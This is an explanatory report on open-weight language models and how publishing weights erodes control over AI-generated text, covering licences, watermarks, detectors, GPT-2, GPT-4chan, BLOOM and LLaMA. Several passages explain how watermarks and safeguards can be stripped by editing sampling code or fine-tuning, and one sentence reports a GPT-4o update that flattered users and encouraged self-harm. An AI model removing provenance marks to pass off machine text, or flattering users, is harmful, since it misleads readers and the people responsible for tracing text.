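# Open-weight language models and control over AI-generated text

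## What a developer gives up when it publishes a model's weights

An open-weight language model is a program for analysing or producing text, and anyone can download its weights, the numbers it learned during training. Google published the weights of BERT in 2018, the international research project BigScience published those of BLOOM in 2022, and Meta published those of LLaMA in 2023. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machine, alter it and pass it on, and the developer (the organisation that trained the model) sees none of the resulting text. Other companies keep their weights private and offer access only through an app or a programming interface (API). When people use these hosted models, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, all the text produced passes through the company's systems before it reaches them.

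### How a model produces a sentence

Language models process text in units called tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. A common word is usually one token, while a rare surname may take several. Given the start of a text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After the words "The last ferry leaves at", a model might give "midnight" a probability of 0.40, "six" 0.25 and "noon" 0.15, and divide the remaining 0.20 among tens of thousands of other tokens.

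Separate software then picks one token. It can always take the most likely one, but more often it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, which engineers call sampling. To do this, it generates a random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.40 gives "midnight", a number from 0.40 to 0.65 gives "six", and so on. The software adds the chosen token to the text, the model computes new probabilities, and the cycle repeats.

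A language model's weights determine the probability of each possible next token, and separate sampling code then picks one. Training adjusts the weights, which number from hundreds of millions in a small model to a trillion in some recent ones, until the probabilities fit real text. Whoever runs the model can rewrite the sampling code. *Detecting AI fingerprints* (Srinivasan, 2024) compares sampling to a roll of "virtual dice", which a provider can load so that its output carries a hidden pattern. Users who download the weights control the sampling themselves and can leave that pattern out.

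Google trained BERT to fill in words hidden from a passage, using the context on both sides. In "The last ___ leaves at midnight", the words after the gap help as much as the words before it. Models trained this way are good for sorting and searching text but poorly suited to writing it. BLOOM and LLaMA learned only to predict the next token, so they can keep producing prose as long as someone runs them.

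Older, BERT-type text models dominated the early years of open release. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analysed the download records of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing weights. Among its most downloaded models, BERT-type models took 76.8% of downloads before late 2022 and 32.8% in 2025. The share of left-to-right text models rose from 8.1% to 20.8%, and image and audio models made up much of the rest. Publishing weights therefore became common practice when most of the published models produced little text that anyone would want to trace.

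### Open weights and open source

The term "open-weight" means only that a model's weights can be downloaded, though people often call all these models "open source". According to the Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev*, the group's definition of open source AI, approved in October 2024, requires the weights, the code that built and trained the system, the code that assembled the dataset, and either the training data or enough detail to reproduce it.

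Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reviewed sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the data recipe. Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to about 39% in 2025. Withholding the data hardly affects control over text, since anyone can run a model with the weights alone. It matters more to people who want to know what a model was trained on, including how much of the text came from other models.

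### Means of control, before and after release

A company that hosts its own model has at least five ways to control what happens with it. Publishing the weights weakens each to a different degree.

| Means of control | Hosted model | Once the weights are downloadable |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | The provider can check, limit or ban users | The developer can screen the first downloaders; copies then circulate |
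| Usage rules | The provider can enforce them by cutting off access | The licence remains, with legal action as the remedy |
| Logs of outputs | The provider can store and search them | The developer has none; a third-party host may keep its own |
| Marking during sampling | The provider's software can mark what it generates | Whoever runs the model can switch the marking off |
| Withdrawal | The provider can roll back or retire the model | The developer can stop distributing it; existing copies keep working |

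The first thing a developer gives up is user accounts, which other controls depend on. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), an API lets a company check who its customers are, watch for misuse and enforce its policies. A developer that publishes weights can require people to fill in a form before downloading them, as Meta does for many of its Llama models. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) doubt that such forms keep anybody out for long. They point to Meta's first LLaMA, which was meant for approved researchers but soon became available to the public.

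A developer that publishes a model's weights can still restrict their use on paper, through the licence. BLOOM has a type of licence that forbids certain uses, and *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) gives disinformation and surveillance as examples. Most popular open-weight models have no such terms. According to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), 61.4% of the top 500 use permissive open-source licences, and 17.8% use custom licences with acceptable-use rules. Apache 2.0, the most common permissive licence, grants rights too broad to allow restrictions on use.

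Licence restrictions tend to disappear as people adapt and repost a model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) compared about 320,000 models on Hugging Face with the models they derive from. About 15% had a different licence from their parent, and the changes were mostly from restrictive terms to looser ones, at times in apparent breach of the original licence. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) followed models into published software and found that restrictive clauses disappeared in 35.5% of those moves. Both studies relied on the licences people declared, so they measure how often restrictions disappear from the stated terms. Nobody has a good way to count how often people then break the original restrictions.

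The loss of logs is the hardest to make up for. A hosted provider can keep every text that its model generates and later check whether a disputed passage came from its service. Srinivasan calls this retrieval-based detection and notes that it requires the company to store its users' texts indefinitely. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish three places where a released model may run: on the user's own hardware, on rented general-purpose cloud machines, or with a company that specialises in hosting models. The developer does not see the output by default in any of them. A specialist host knows which models its customers use and could share some monitoring with the developer, but no third party is available to do this when the model runs on the user's own hardware.

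Marking fails because it takes place in the sampling code, which users of an open model can change. Srinivasan observes that removing a few lines may be enough to disable a watermark that ships with an open model, and Casper and colleagues make the same point about marking schemes that depend on a special sampling procedure. A developer can try to train the mark into the weights instead, but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that users can remove such marks too, by training the model further or editing its weights. The effort this takes varies a good deal between methods.

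A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up the ability to withdraw the model, as two OpenAI releases from 2025 show. In April the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. In August it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which Casper and colleagues report is downloaded more than three million times a month. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that once the models are released, the company can neither add safeguards nor revoke access. It can publish a better version, but users have to choose to install it.

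A developer has the most control over a model before it publishes the weights, because it cannot take them back afterwards. Tse and colleagues describe how the Chinese developer Z.AI, which co-wrote their framework, released its model GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Selected security partners tested the model first. Z.AI then widened access and offered an API, and it published the full weights only after the safety evaluations.

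The loss of control is not total, and its extent depends on where people run the models. The biggest models need expensive hardware and some skill to operate, so many users rent access from a host, which has its own accounts, rules and logs. Tse and colleagues therefore regard hosts and download sites as the main remaining points of control. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests that hosts regularly publish figures on downloads, queries and users, which developers of open models cannot easily collect. But a host can act only on what passes through it, and a user who dislikes its rules can switch to another host or run a smaller model on a desktop computer.

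A hosted provider doesn't have complete control either. Once a user copies a paragraph out of the chat window, the company can't tell where it goes. And many people choose open weights because nobody monitors their use. Kapoor and colleagues mention healthcare and finance, where an organisation may need to keep confidential records on its own machines. A rule that forced every copy of a model to report its output would eliminate that privacy along with the abuse.

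### Altered copies

Many people who use an open-weight model run an altered version of the developer's original file. One routine alteration is fine-tuning, in which someone trains the released model further on a smaller set of texts, for instance to improve its Swahili or to make it answer in the style of a law firm. People also use fine-tuning to remove safeguards, and Casper and colleagues count thousands of text models fine-tuned for that purpose.

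Quantisation stores each weight less precisely to save memory. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 35 at 4 bits, which is small enough for a well-equipped desktop computer. Merging combines the weights of several related models, in the simplest case by averaging them, to produce one model with some traits of each.

Longpre and colleagues found that quantised models rose from 1.1% of downloads in 2023 to 12.2% in 2025, while merged models stayed rare at 1.3%. Three groups that mostly repackage other developers' text and image models accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. Laufer and colleagues traced 146 descendants of a single IBM model, Granite 3.1, across five generations. For a mark in a developer's weights to identify text in practice, it has to survive these routine changes, even if nobody deliberately attacks it.

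### Evidence of where a text came from

Provenance is the record or evidence of a text's origin. A photograph's record can be stored in the file as metadata. Plain text loses any such label when someone copies and pastes it, so the evidence has to come from the words themselves or from an archive of model outputs.

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider adds to a model's word choices. It is too faint for a reader to notice, but a program with the right key can find it. It works only where the wording can vary. Srinivasan points out that the wording can vary a lot in a children's story, less in correct computer code, and not at all in a recital of the Declaration of Independence.

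A detector is a program for judging whether a machine wrote a text. Some detectors look for one provider's watermark. Others look for general differences between human and machine prose, and work without the developer's help. If a watermark detector finds nothing, a person may have written the text, or it may have come from another company's model or a downloaded one with watermarking turned off.

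Two numbers describe how well a detector works. The true positive rate is the share of machine texts that it catches, and the false positive rate is the share of human texts that it wrongly flags. Most detectors compute a score, and the user sets the threshold above which a text counts as machine-made. Lowering the threshold catches more machine texts but also wrongly flags more human ones.

The share of accusations that are false depends on how common machine text is. Suppose a teacher runs a detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% on 1,000 essays. If machines wrote 100 of them, the detector catches 90 and wrongly flags 9 of the 900 human essays, so one accusation in eleven is false. If machines wrote only 10, it catches 9 and wrongly flags about 10, so more than half of the accusations are false. Srinivasan judged that even a 1% false positive rate would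 probably be too high for many uses, including education.

Some language models in circulation mark their output, others do not, and users can alter many of them. Teachers, editors and readers therefore need to know whether anyone can still trace the origin of a text. Developers have a related problem, because they gather much of their training text from the web, where machine output now mixes with human writing, and too much machine output can make the next model worse. A company that hosts its own model can mark or log what the model produces and leave it out of the next training set. It has no such record for text from other companies' models or from the many private copies of open-weight models. It is therefore unclear whether one firm, acting alone, can still control the quality of the text it trains on.

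## The first released models, from BERT to BLOOM, 2018 to 2022

Google released BERT in October 2018 in two sizes, with 110 million and 340 million weights. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (*BERT*, 2018) trained it on about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia, having it predict 15% of the tokens. They replaced most of these tokens with a blank, but swapped one in ten for a random token and left another one in ten unchanged. They did this because ordinary text contains no blanks, so a model trained only on blanks would have been badly prepared for it.

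Anyone could download BERT's weights, add a small output layer and fine-tune the model to answer questions about a passage or to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Devlin and colleagues did this for eleven such tasks and set a new record on each. With the published weights, others could repeat any of the results in an hour on one of Google's specialised cloud chips or in a few hours on a graphics processor.

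Generating text with BERT is harder, because it predicts a missing word from the words on both sides, and a new text has no words yet. In *BERT has a Mouth, and It Must Speak*, Wang and Cho (2019) started with a row of 40 blanks, picked a position at random, drew a token from BERT's probabilities for that position, and repeated this many times, reopening positions they had already filled. Human judges rated the fluency of 100 sentences from each model on a four-point scale. The larger BERT averaged 2.37 and the smaller one 2.65, compared with 2.80 for GPT, a left-to-right OpenAI model about the size of the smaller BERT. BERT's sentences were more varied than GPT's.

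BERT can generate text only slightly worse than that of a left-to-right model of its day. The procedure is the bigger handicap, because the user has to fix the length in advance and run the model over the whole sentence again for every token it changes. Developers who wanted prose chose left-to-right models instead. BERT and its descendants matter here mostly because they are good at classifying text and can be used to detect whether a machine wrote it.

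### GPT-2's staged release

The first public argument about withholding a language model concerned GPT-2, which OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights and had learned to predict the next token on eight million web pages. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses OpenAI feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive posts, and spam and phishing. OpenAI published only the smallest version, with 124 million weights, and withheld the larger ones, the training data and the training code. It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped to keep their number small at first and give the field time to discuss what to publish.

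OpenAI then released larger versions, with 355 million weights in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Four outside research groups studied the unreleased versions under legal agreements. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what two of the groups found. At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain showed people news stories in which GPT-2 had continued a real opening. Readers who noticed mistakes often excused them because the story seemed plausible. A group at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writing, and the model then produced text consistent with the ideology of that writing.

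The Cornell results helped OpenAI decide to publish the full model. People gave the 355-million-parameter version's text a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version's 6.72 and the full model's 6.91. OpenAI reasoned that since the last increase was small, publishing the full model would add little to the risk.

By then, two master's students at Brown University with no previous experience in language modelling, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had already published their own copy of GPT-2, a model of the same size, in August 2019. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided. They adapted the code of Grover, a model that researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had built to study fake news. For training text, they followed OpenAI's description and collected web pages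 that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Their model predicted text about as well as GPT-2 on most of the standard test sets.

Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, also replicated GPT-2 and planned to publish the result, but decided against it after talking to other researchers. His decision made no difference to availability once another team had released its replication. Training costs have also fallen considerably since then. Willison (2024), in *28th May 2024*, reports that the programmer Andrej Karpathy's code could train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 from scratch in 90 minutes for $20.

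### Whether withholding the weights did any good

Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, described language researchers' reaction to OpenAI's decision as largely negative. Some thought the model was nothing special and suspected OpenAI of seeking publicity. Packt Hub collected responses, including one in which the researcher Anima Anandkumar accused the company of spreading fear and hindering reproducible science. Her complaint about reproducibility has some force, since outsiders need to run a model to check claims about it.

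The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued that comparisons with older tools such as Photoshop understated the danger, because fake media had never been so easy to make and people had never relied so much on social media to find out what was true. The essay defended the practice of weighing a model's likely misuse before release, whatever one thought of GPT-2 itself.

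The two sides also disagreed about who would gain most from a release. Gokaslan and colleagues, like Grover's developers before them, argued that large language models were the best available tool for detecting text from other large language models, so withholding them hurt defenders. Solaiman and colleagues agreed that defenders would benefit, but pointed out that a release also helps people who misuse the model, and that the defences are imperfect. OpenAI's experiments later weakened the case for releasing generators as a defence. When its researchers trained a BERT-type model and a GPT-2 of similar size to recognise GPT-2's output, the BERT-type model did consistently better. Defenders needed samples of GPT-2's output, which OpenAI had published in May, more than they needed GPT-2 as a detector.

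OpenAI reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay could have worked, or few people may have wanted to misuse a model that still strayed off topic. OpenAI had mainly watched public forums, and Solaiman and colleagues conceded that a government or a skilled criminal group would probably have escaped notice. Jack Clark, who helped write the GPT-2 announcement, later became more sceptical of forecasts of risk. Willison (2024), in *3rd June 2024*, quotes his warning against using imagined future risks to justify present policy.

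OpenAI could have kept a model of this size out of general circulation for only about six months, because the Brown students' copy appeared that long after the announcement. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that secrecy was no longer workable once OpenAI had described the method and released the smaller versions. Staged release gave researchers time to study GPT-2 and build a detector for it, but it gave OpenAI no control over what people wrote with the model afterwards.

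### A detector for GPT-2

OpenAI's first detector counted words and pairs of words. On samples that were half machine-written, where guessing would have scored 50%, it classified 88% of texts correctly when the smallest GPT-2 had written the machine half, but only 74% when the full model had. For the November release, the company built a new detector by fine-tuning RoBERTa, Facebook's retrained version of BERT, on GPT-2's output and on human-written pages like those GPT-2 had learned from. The new detector was about 95% accurate.

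Solaiman and colleagues tested detection under favourable conditions, using equal numbers of human and machine texts, each 510 tokens long. Accuracy was lower on shorter texts and passed 90% only at around 70 English words, which is longer than many comments and most headlines.

The detector's accuracy also depended on how the user had sampled the text, which anyone with the weights can change. One common setting, called top-k, restricts each draw to the most likely tokens, such as the top 40. When the researchers trained a detector only on top-k text and tested it on text drawn from the full range of tokens, it did no better than chance. They largely solved the problem by training on text from nucleus sampling, which draws from a pool of likely tokens that shrinks as the model becomes more certain. That detector scored between 94% and 97% on the full model's output under all three settings.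 Top-k text is the easiest kind for automatic detectors to identify, but it seems to be the hardest for people, according to an experiment that Solaiman and colleagues cite.

Fine-tuning made detection harder. A simple method that judged a text by GPT-2's own probabilities was 83% to 85% accurate on ordinary top-k output, but only 76% accurate after the researchers fine-tuned the generator on Amazon reviews. Grover's detector also missed most of the output from Middlebury's fine-tuned models. But it hardly ever mislabelled human writing, so the Middlebury group thought it could still help investigators, who would have reason to suspect a language model if it flagged even 1% or 2% of the posts from a network of accounts.

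OpenAI judged 95% too low for a detector used alone. It recommended combining the detector with human judgement and metadata, such as how fast someone writes or how many accounts share an internet address. It also published the detector's code, which helped other researchers and let anyone trying to avoid detection test their text in advance.

### GPT-4chan

In 2021, the volunteer research group EleutherAI published GPT-J, a left-to-right model with six billion weights. Yannic Kilcher, who makes YouTube videos about machine learning, fine-tuned it on more than three years of posts from /pol/, the "Politically Incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan. Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* puts the training set at about 134.5 million posts. In 2022, Kilcher flooded the same board with posts from the resulting model, which he called GPT-4chan, without telling the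 other users.

According to The Next Web, the first bot ran for 48 hours, and nine more joined it for the last 24. Kilcher then improved the bots and ran them for another day. Some users suspected that a machine was writing the posts, while others blamed undercover government officials. Fortune (2022) reported that many readers thought a person had written them.

Press reports give different numbers of posts, mostly because some figures cover a single day and others the whole run. Engadget's *AI trained on 4chan's most hateful board is just as toxic* reports 15,000 posts in 24 hours from ten bots, and Fortune gives the same number. The Gradient gives 15,000 for the busiest day and over 30,000 for the whole run, and *Automated Trolling*, a University of Pittsburgh case study, also puts the total at about 30,000. Analytics India Magazine gives 1,500 for the day, but this is probably a typo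 for 15,000, since its total is also 30,000. Kilcher claimed that the bots wrote more than 10% of the board's posts that day. The counts also seem to come from Kilcher, and no independent count has appeared.

Even with a share as large as ten per cent, a good detector would have struggled. If the bots' 15,000 posts made up a tenth of the board, people wrote the other 135,000. A detector that caught 95% of machine posts and wrongly flagged 5% of human ones would have flagged 14,250 bot posts and 6,750 human ones, so nearly a third of its flags would have been wrong. The actual figures would probably have been worse, because forum posts are short and Kilcher had fine-tuned the model. The users who worked out that bots were posting relied on behaviour more than on wording. They noticed how often the bots posted and how many empty replies they sent. People on the board also send replies without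 text, but they usually attach an image, which GPT-4chan could not do. In 2019, OpenAI had recommended using this sort of evidence.

EleutherAI was not involved. It had no account to suspend and no record of the output, although Kilcher kept a log of the bots' exchanges. GPT-J's Apache 2.0 licence did not require users to disclose that a machine had written a text. If Kilcher had used a hosted model, the provider could have noticed thousands of abusive posts coming from one customer and cut off access. Because he had downloaded the model, only he and 4chan's moderators could stop the bots.

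Kilcher also published the fine-tuned weights on Hugging Face. The site took them down, but by then people had downloaded them over 1,400 times. AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber’s language model prank* describes a statement of condemnation led by two Stanford academics, the computer scientist Percy Liang and political scientist Rob Reich. The statement may have discouraged imitators, but it had no effect on copies people already had.

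### BLOOM and the duty to disclose

BigScience tried to deal with undisclosed machine text through a licence. *Notes on BLOOM, RAIL and openness of AI* describes the project as a network of more than 1,000 researchers, facilitated by Hugging Face. In July 2022, BigScience released BLOOM, a left-to-right model with 176 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. BLOOM can produce text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages.

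The licence, dated 19 May 2022, is a Responsible AI License, or RAIL (BigScience, 2022). It lets people use, alter and share the model for free but lists thirteen forbidden uses. The fifth is to generate or spread content "without expressly and intelligibly disclaiming that the text is machine generated", where "disclaiming" means stating openly. The clause applies "in any context", including posts, articles, tweets and chatbots. Because it covers generating as well as spreading, a strict reading would require a label even on a draft that nobody else sees.

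Other paragraphs of the licence extend the restrictions to later users. Anyone who shares BLOOM or an altered version, or hosts it for others, must include the same restrictions in their own terms. Altered versions include new models trained on BLOOM's output to perform similarly. BigScience claims no rights in the text BLOOM generates but holds the user accountable for it. BigScience also reserves the right to restrict the model remotely if someone breaks the rules. It does not explain in the licence how it would do this, and it has no connection to a copy running on a private machine.

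A researcher in linguistic steganography soon objected to the disclosure rule in *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a discussion that BigScience had opened on Hugging Face. Linguistic steganography hides a secret message in ordinary-looking text, and it may one day help people get round censorship. Labelling the text as machine-written would defeat the purpose. BigScience promised to discuss the objection.

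### Enforcing the clause

If Kilcher had used BLOOM instead of GPT-J, he would have broken the disclosure rule with the bots' first post. The rule requires the user to add a label, and without one the text looks like any other on the board. BigScience would have had to discover the breach and prove that BLOOM, or a model derived from it, wrote the posts. Kilcher's video would have made this easy, but someone running a disinformation campaign would not publish one.

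McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) write in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* that tools for checking compliance with such clauses are "severely lacking". Software can scan published code for a licensed model, but it can't easily detect what people do with that model. They suggest that watermarks or other ways of tracing output could help. The disclosure clause was meant to make up for the lack of such technical marks, but checking compliance with it would then depend on them.

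A developer with proof would still need a legal basis for a claim, and Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that United States law provides one. An open licence usually works because the licensor owns a copyright and can withdraw permission from people who break the conditions. Henderson and Lemley think copyright probably does not protect model weights, which are numbers produced by an automatic process. The developer could argue instead that the user broke a contract, but some American courts refuse to enforce contracts that forbid copying that copyright law allows.

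A contract also binds only the people who agreed to it. If a BLOOM user posts an unlabelled article and a stranger reposts it, the stranger has no agreement with BigScience. Henderson and Lemley observe that terms of use do not bind people who get the output from someone else.

Nobody appears to have sued over BLOOM's disclosure clause. Henderson and Lemley found in late 2024 that no developer had sued for damages or an injunction over its terms of use, although some had suspended accounts. They point to image generators as the obvious test. The licences for the Stable Diffusion models prohibit uses that include making sexual images of real people without their consent. Many users have made such images anyway, and no developer has sued them. San Francisco's city attorney sued website owners over such images, but under consumer protection law. In 2025 McDuff and colleagues still described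 responsible-use clauses as untested in court.

Some people doubt that BigScience wrote its licences to be enforced in court. In *Open RAIL M Unclear*, Mitchell (2023) examined the more general licence that followed BLOOM's and wondered whether its drafters cared more about expressing ethical concern than about pursuing offenders. Mitchell thought they could have put more into the terms if they had meant to enforce them.

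The clause can still influence people who intend to follow the rules. A company with a legal department will probably read it, and a host that has to pass it on to customers can suspend those who ignore it. The clause does little to restrain anonymous users with their own hardware, who are also the hardest to trace by other means.

Few developers have adopted the disclosure rule since. McDuff and colleagues found that 12.1% of the roughly 650,000 models on Hugging Face that declared a licence in 2025 used one with behavioural restrictions. They also ran a website that helps people write such licences, and only 18% of the 308 licences created there included an optional rule on labelling published machine text. Some developers have dropped use restrictions. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, attached them to its V3 model but released the later R1 under the MIT licence, which has none.

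## LLaMA and the spread of open-weight models since 2023

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion weights. The largest had just over a third as many weights as BLOOM, but Meta trained it on about four times as much text. The version with 13 billion weights could run on a single graphics card, and in Meta's tests it did better on most tasks than GPT-3, a hosted OpenAI model with 175 billion weights.

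Researchers had to apply to Meta for LLaMA's weights, and the licence ruled out commercial use. On 3 March, about a week after applications opened, someone posted a torrent of the model on 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. A torrent lets people download pieces of a file from one another's computers, so Meta had no central server to shut down. Fortune (2023) observed that anyone could now download LLaMA, tamper with it and use it as they liked. Meta said it would continue sharing its research.

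The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023) quoted the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish telling people to expect "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". The leak also let people get around a developer's restrictions much faster than they had with GPT-2. Brown students needed six months and about $50,000 of computing to copy GPT-2, while copying LLaMA only required downloading it.

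### Alpaca, and models on laptops

LLaMA could continue a text but had little training in following instructions, so a user who typed a question might get another question back. In *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*, Willison called this LLaMA's biggest weakness.

Ten days after the leak, a Stanford group published a cheap way to make LLaMA follow instructions. In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) started with 175 human-written instructions and answers. They gave samples of these to text-davinci-003, a hosted OpenAI model, and had it write new instructions and answers to produce a set of 52,000 examples. The queries cost just under $500, according to a Hackster article also titled *Alpaca*, and fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA on the examples brought the total to less than $600. In a blind comparison, members of the group preferred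 Alpaca's answers 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. The test was small and the judges had a stake in the result, but it suggests the two models were roughly equal on everyday requests.

OpenAI's terms barred customers from using its output to build competing models. Its servers had produced all 52,000 answers used to train Alpaca, so it could have logged them, but it could not see what people later wrote with the model.

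Taori and colleagues put a demonstration online, with software that filtered harmful content and watermarked the output. They also published their data and training code, so anyone with LLaMA's weights could repeat the training and get a model without the filter or watermark. They later took the demonstration offline, partly because of hosting costs, but this did not affect other people's copies.

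Meanwhile, the programmer Georgi Gerganov had written llama.cpp, a free program that runs LLaMA on an ordinary laptop. It relies on quantisation, which at 4 bits per weight shrinks the smallest LLaMA to about 3.5 gigabytes, small enough to fit in a laptop's memory. By 14 March, Willison had reported that the model was running on an old Pixel 5 phone at one token per second, or about 45 words a minute.

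### From Llama 2 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

In July 2023, Meta released Llama 2 for commercial use and stopped trying to choose who could use it, though companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission. The licence barred everyone from using the model's output to improve other language models. Meta's acceptable-use policy also forbade people to present the output as human-written. This rule is weaker than BLOOM's because someone can post the text without saying who wrote it.

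The French company Mistral went further that September by releasing Mistral 7B under the Apache 2.0 licence, which has no rules on use. It announced the model by posting a torrent link, the same method people had used six months earlier to get round Meta's restrictions.

These early models were well behind the hosted ones. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, combined four benchmarks and scaled each so that the best result of the period counted as 100. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the OpenAI model then behind the free version of ChatGPT, averaged 75.7, while the largest Llama 2 averaged 39.9. Open-weight models did not pass GPT-3.5 Turbo's score until July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights. That December, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which scored 94.1 against 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

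In January 2025, DeepSeek followed V3 with R1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. R1 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token, a design called a mixture of experts. This saves computation but not memory, because all the weights have to be available. Even at 4 bits per weight, R1 would need over 300 gigabytes. The Chinese company Alibaba, by contrast, has released its Qwen models in many sizes, some with fewer than a billion weights. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight text generator since GPT-2.

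*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists the main releases since then, most of them Chinese: GLM-5 and its successors from Z.AI, and Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI. Kimi K3.1 Pro followed in November 2026, and Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December.

Some licences have become more permissive and others more restrictive. Google reserved the right to remotely restrict use of its first three generations of Gemma models, as BigScience had with BLOOM, but Lambert notes that Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0. The licences for Kimi K3 and Meta's new Muse Spark Open require larger companies that sell access to the model to make a separate agreement with its developer. These terms protect the developer's revenue but don't help anyone identify text the model generated.

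### How far open-weight models lag behind

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models lag behind publicly available hosted ones. For each open-weight model, he looked up when a hosted model had first reached its score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a scale for comparing models over time.

| Open-weight model | Weights published | Lag on that day |
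|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 1 December 2026 | 175 days |

The lag grows daily until someone publishes a better open-weight model. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model overall, was 93 days behind, and Ergo, the best American one, was 177 days behind. Raschka cautions that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they had not released.

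Other measures give longer lags. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own index. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months where the test questions were public, but eight to ten months where they were private. One possible reason is that developers of open-weight models tune them more closely to the public tests.

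The lag matters less for control over text than these figures suggest, because writing a passable news story or product review takes far less ability than leading a benchmark. Readers already found GPT-2's news stories fairly credible in 2019. The most capable open-weight models are also the hardest to run privately. Ergo has about a trillion weights, so most people will use it through a host. Someone who wants to avoid the host's logs will probably choose a smaller, older model, and such models have been good enough for ordinary prose for years.

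### What download counts show

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked downloads, including automated ones, of about 1,500 text-generating models on Hugging Face. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, American models 723 million and European models 163 million. Chinese models had taken the lead only in summer 2025. Qwen alone had 942 million downloads, about twice as many as Llama.

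Developers who adapt models have switched in the same way. Qwen was the base for 1% of new fine-tuned and otherwise adapted models in January 2024 and 69% in February 2026. Llama's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%. Meta was the obvious company to ask for safeguards in 2023, but any safeguards it now adds to its weights would reach a small minority of new adaptations.

About three quarters of the downloads were of models with fewer than 10 billion weights, which can run on a good laptop. This suggests a lot of private use, but Lambert and Brand warn that automated software inflates the counts, particularly for small models. Every request for a model's files counts as a download, even when the same program makes it repeatedly. The counts can also understate use, since a company may download a model once and then serve it to millions of customers. The figures exclude other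 download sites, such as China's ModelScope.

Longpre and colleagues tried to remove automated traffic by counting at most one download per user per day. They counted only models less than a year old, because testing software keeps downloading old models that hardly anyone uses. They also included image and audio models. For models created between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese organisations accounted for 17.1% of downloads, American organisations for 15.8%, unaffiliated individuals for 33.8%, and international or online groups for 23.8%. China's lead is much narrower on this count. More than half of the downloads were of models uploaded by people or groups outside any national industry, many of whom adapt or repackage other developers' models.

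### What token counts show

Routing services give a better measure of how much text people generate with open-weight models than download counts do. OpenRouter, the best known, passes customers' requests to hundreds of models, both hosted and open-weight, and counts the tokens. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 100 trillion of these tokens and found that open-weight models handled about a third by late 2025. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (Tunguz) later put their share at 69.1% of the tokens for which the model was named. On a similar service run by the software company Vercel, open-weight models passed half of all tokens for the first time in August 2026, reaching 56% (Kitson, 2026, *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*).

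*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports that OpenRouter's traffic grew from 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026. It reached 210 trillion in the week to 22 November, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). A single model can account for much of this traffic. In the first week of December, OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* showed 77.8 trillion tokens for one version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, more than the other nine models in the top ten combined.

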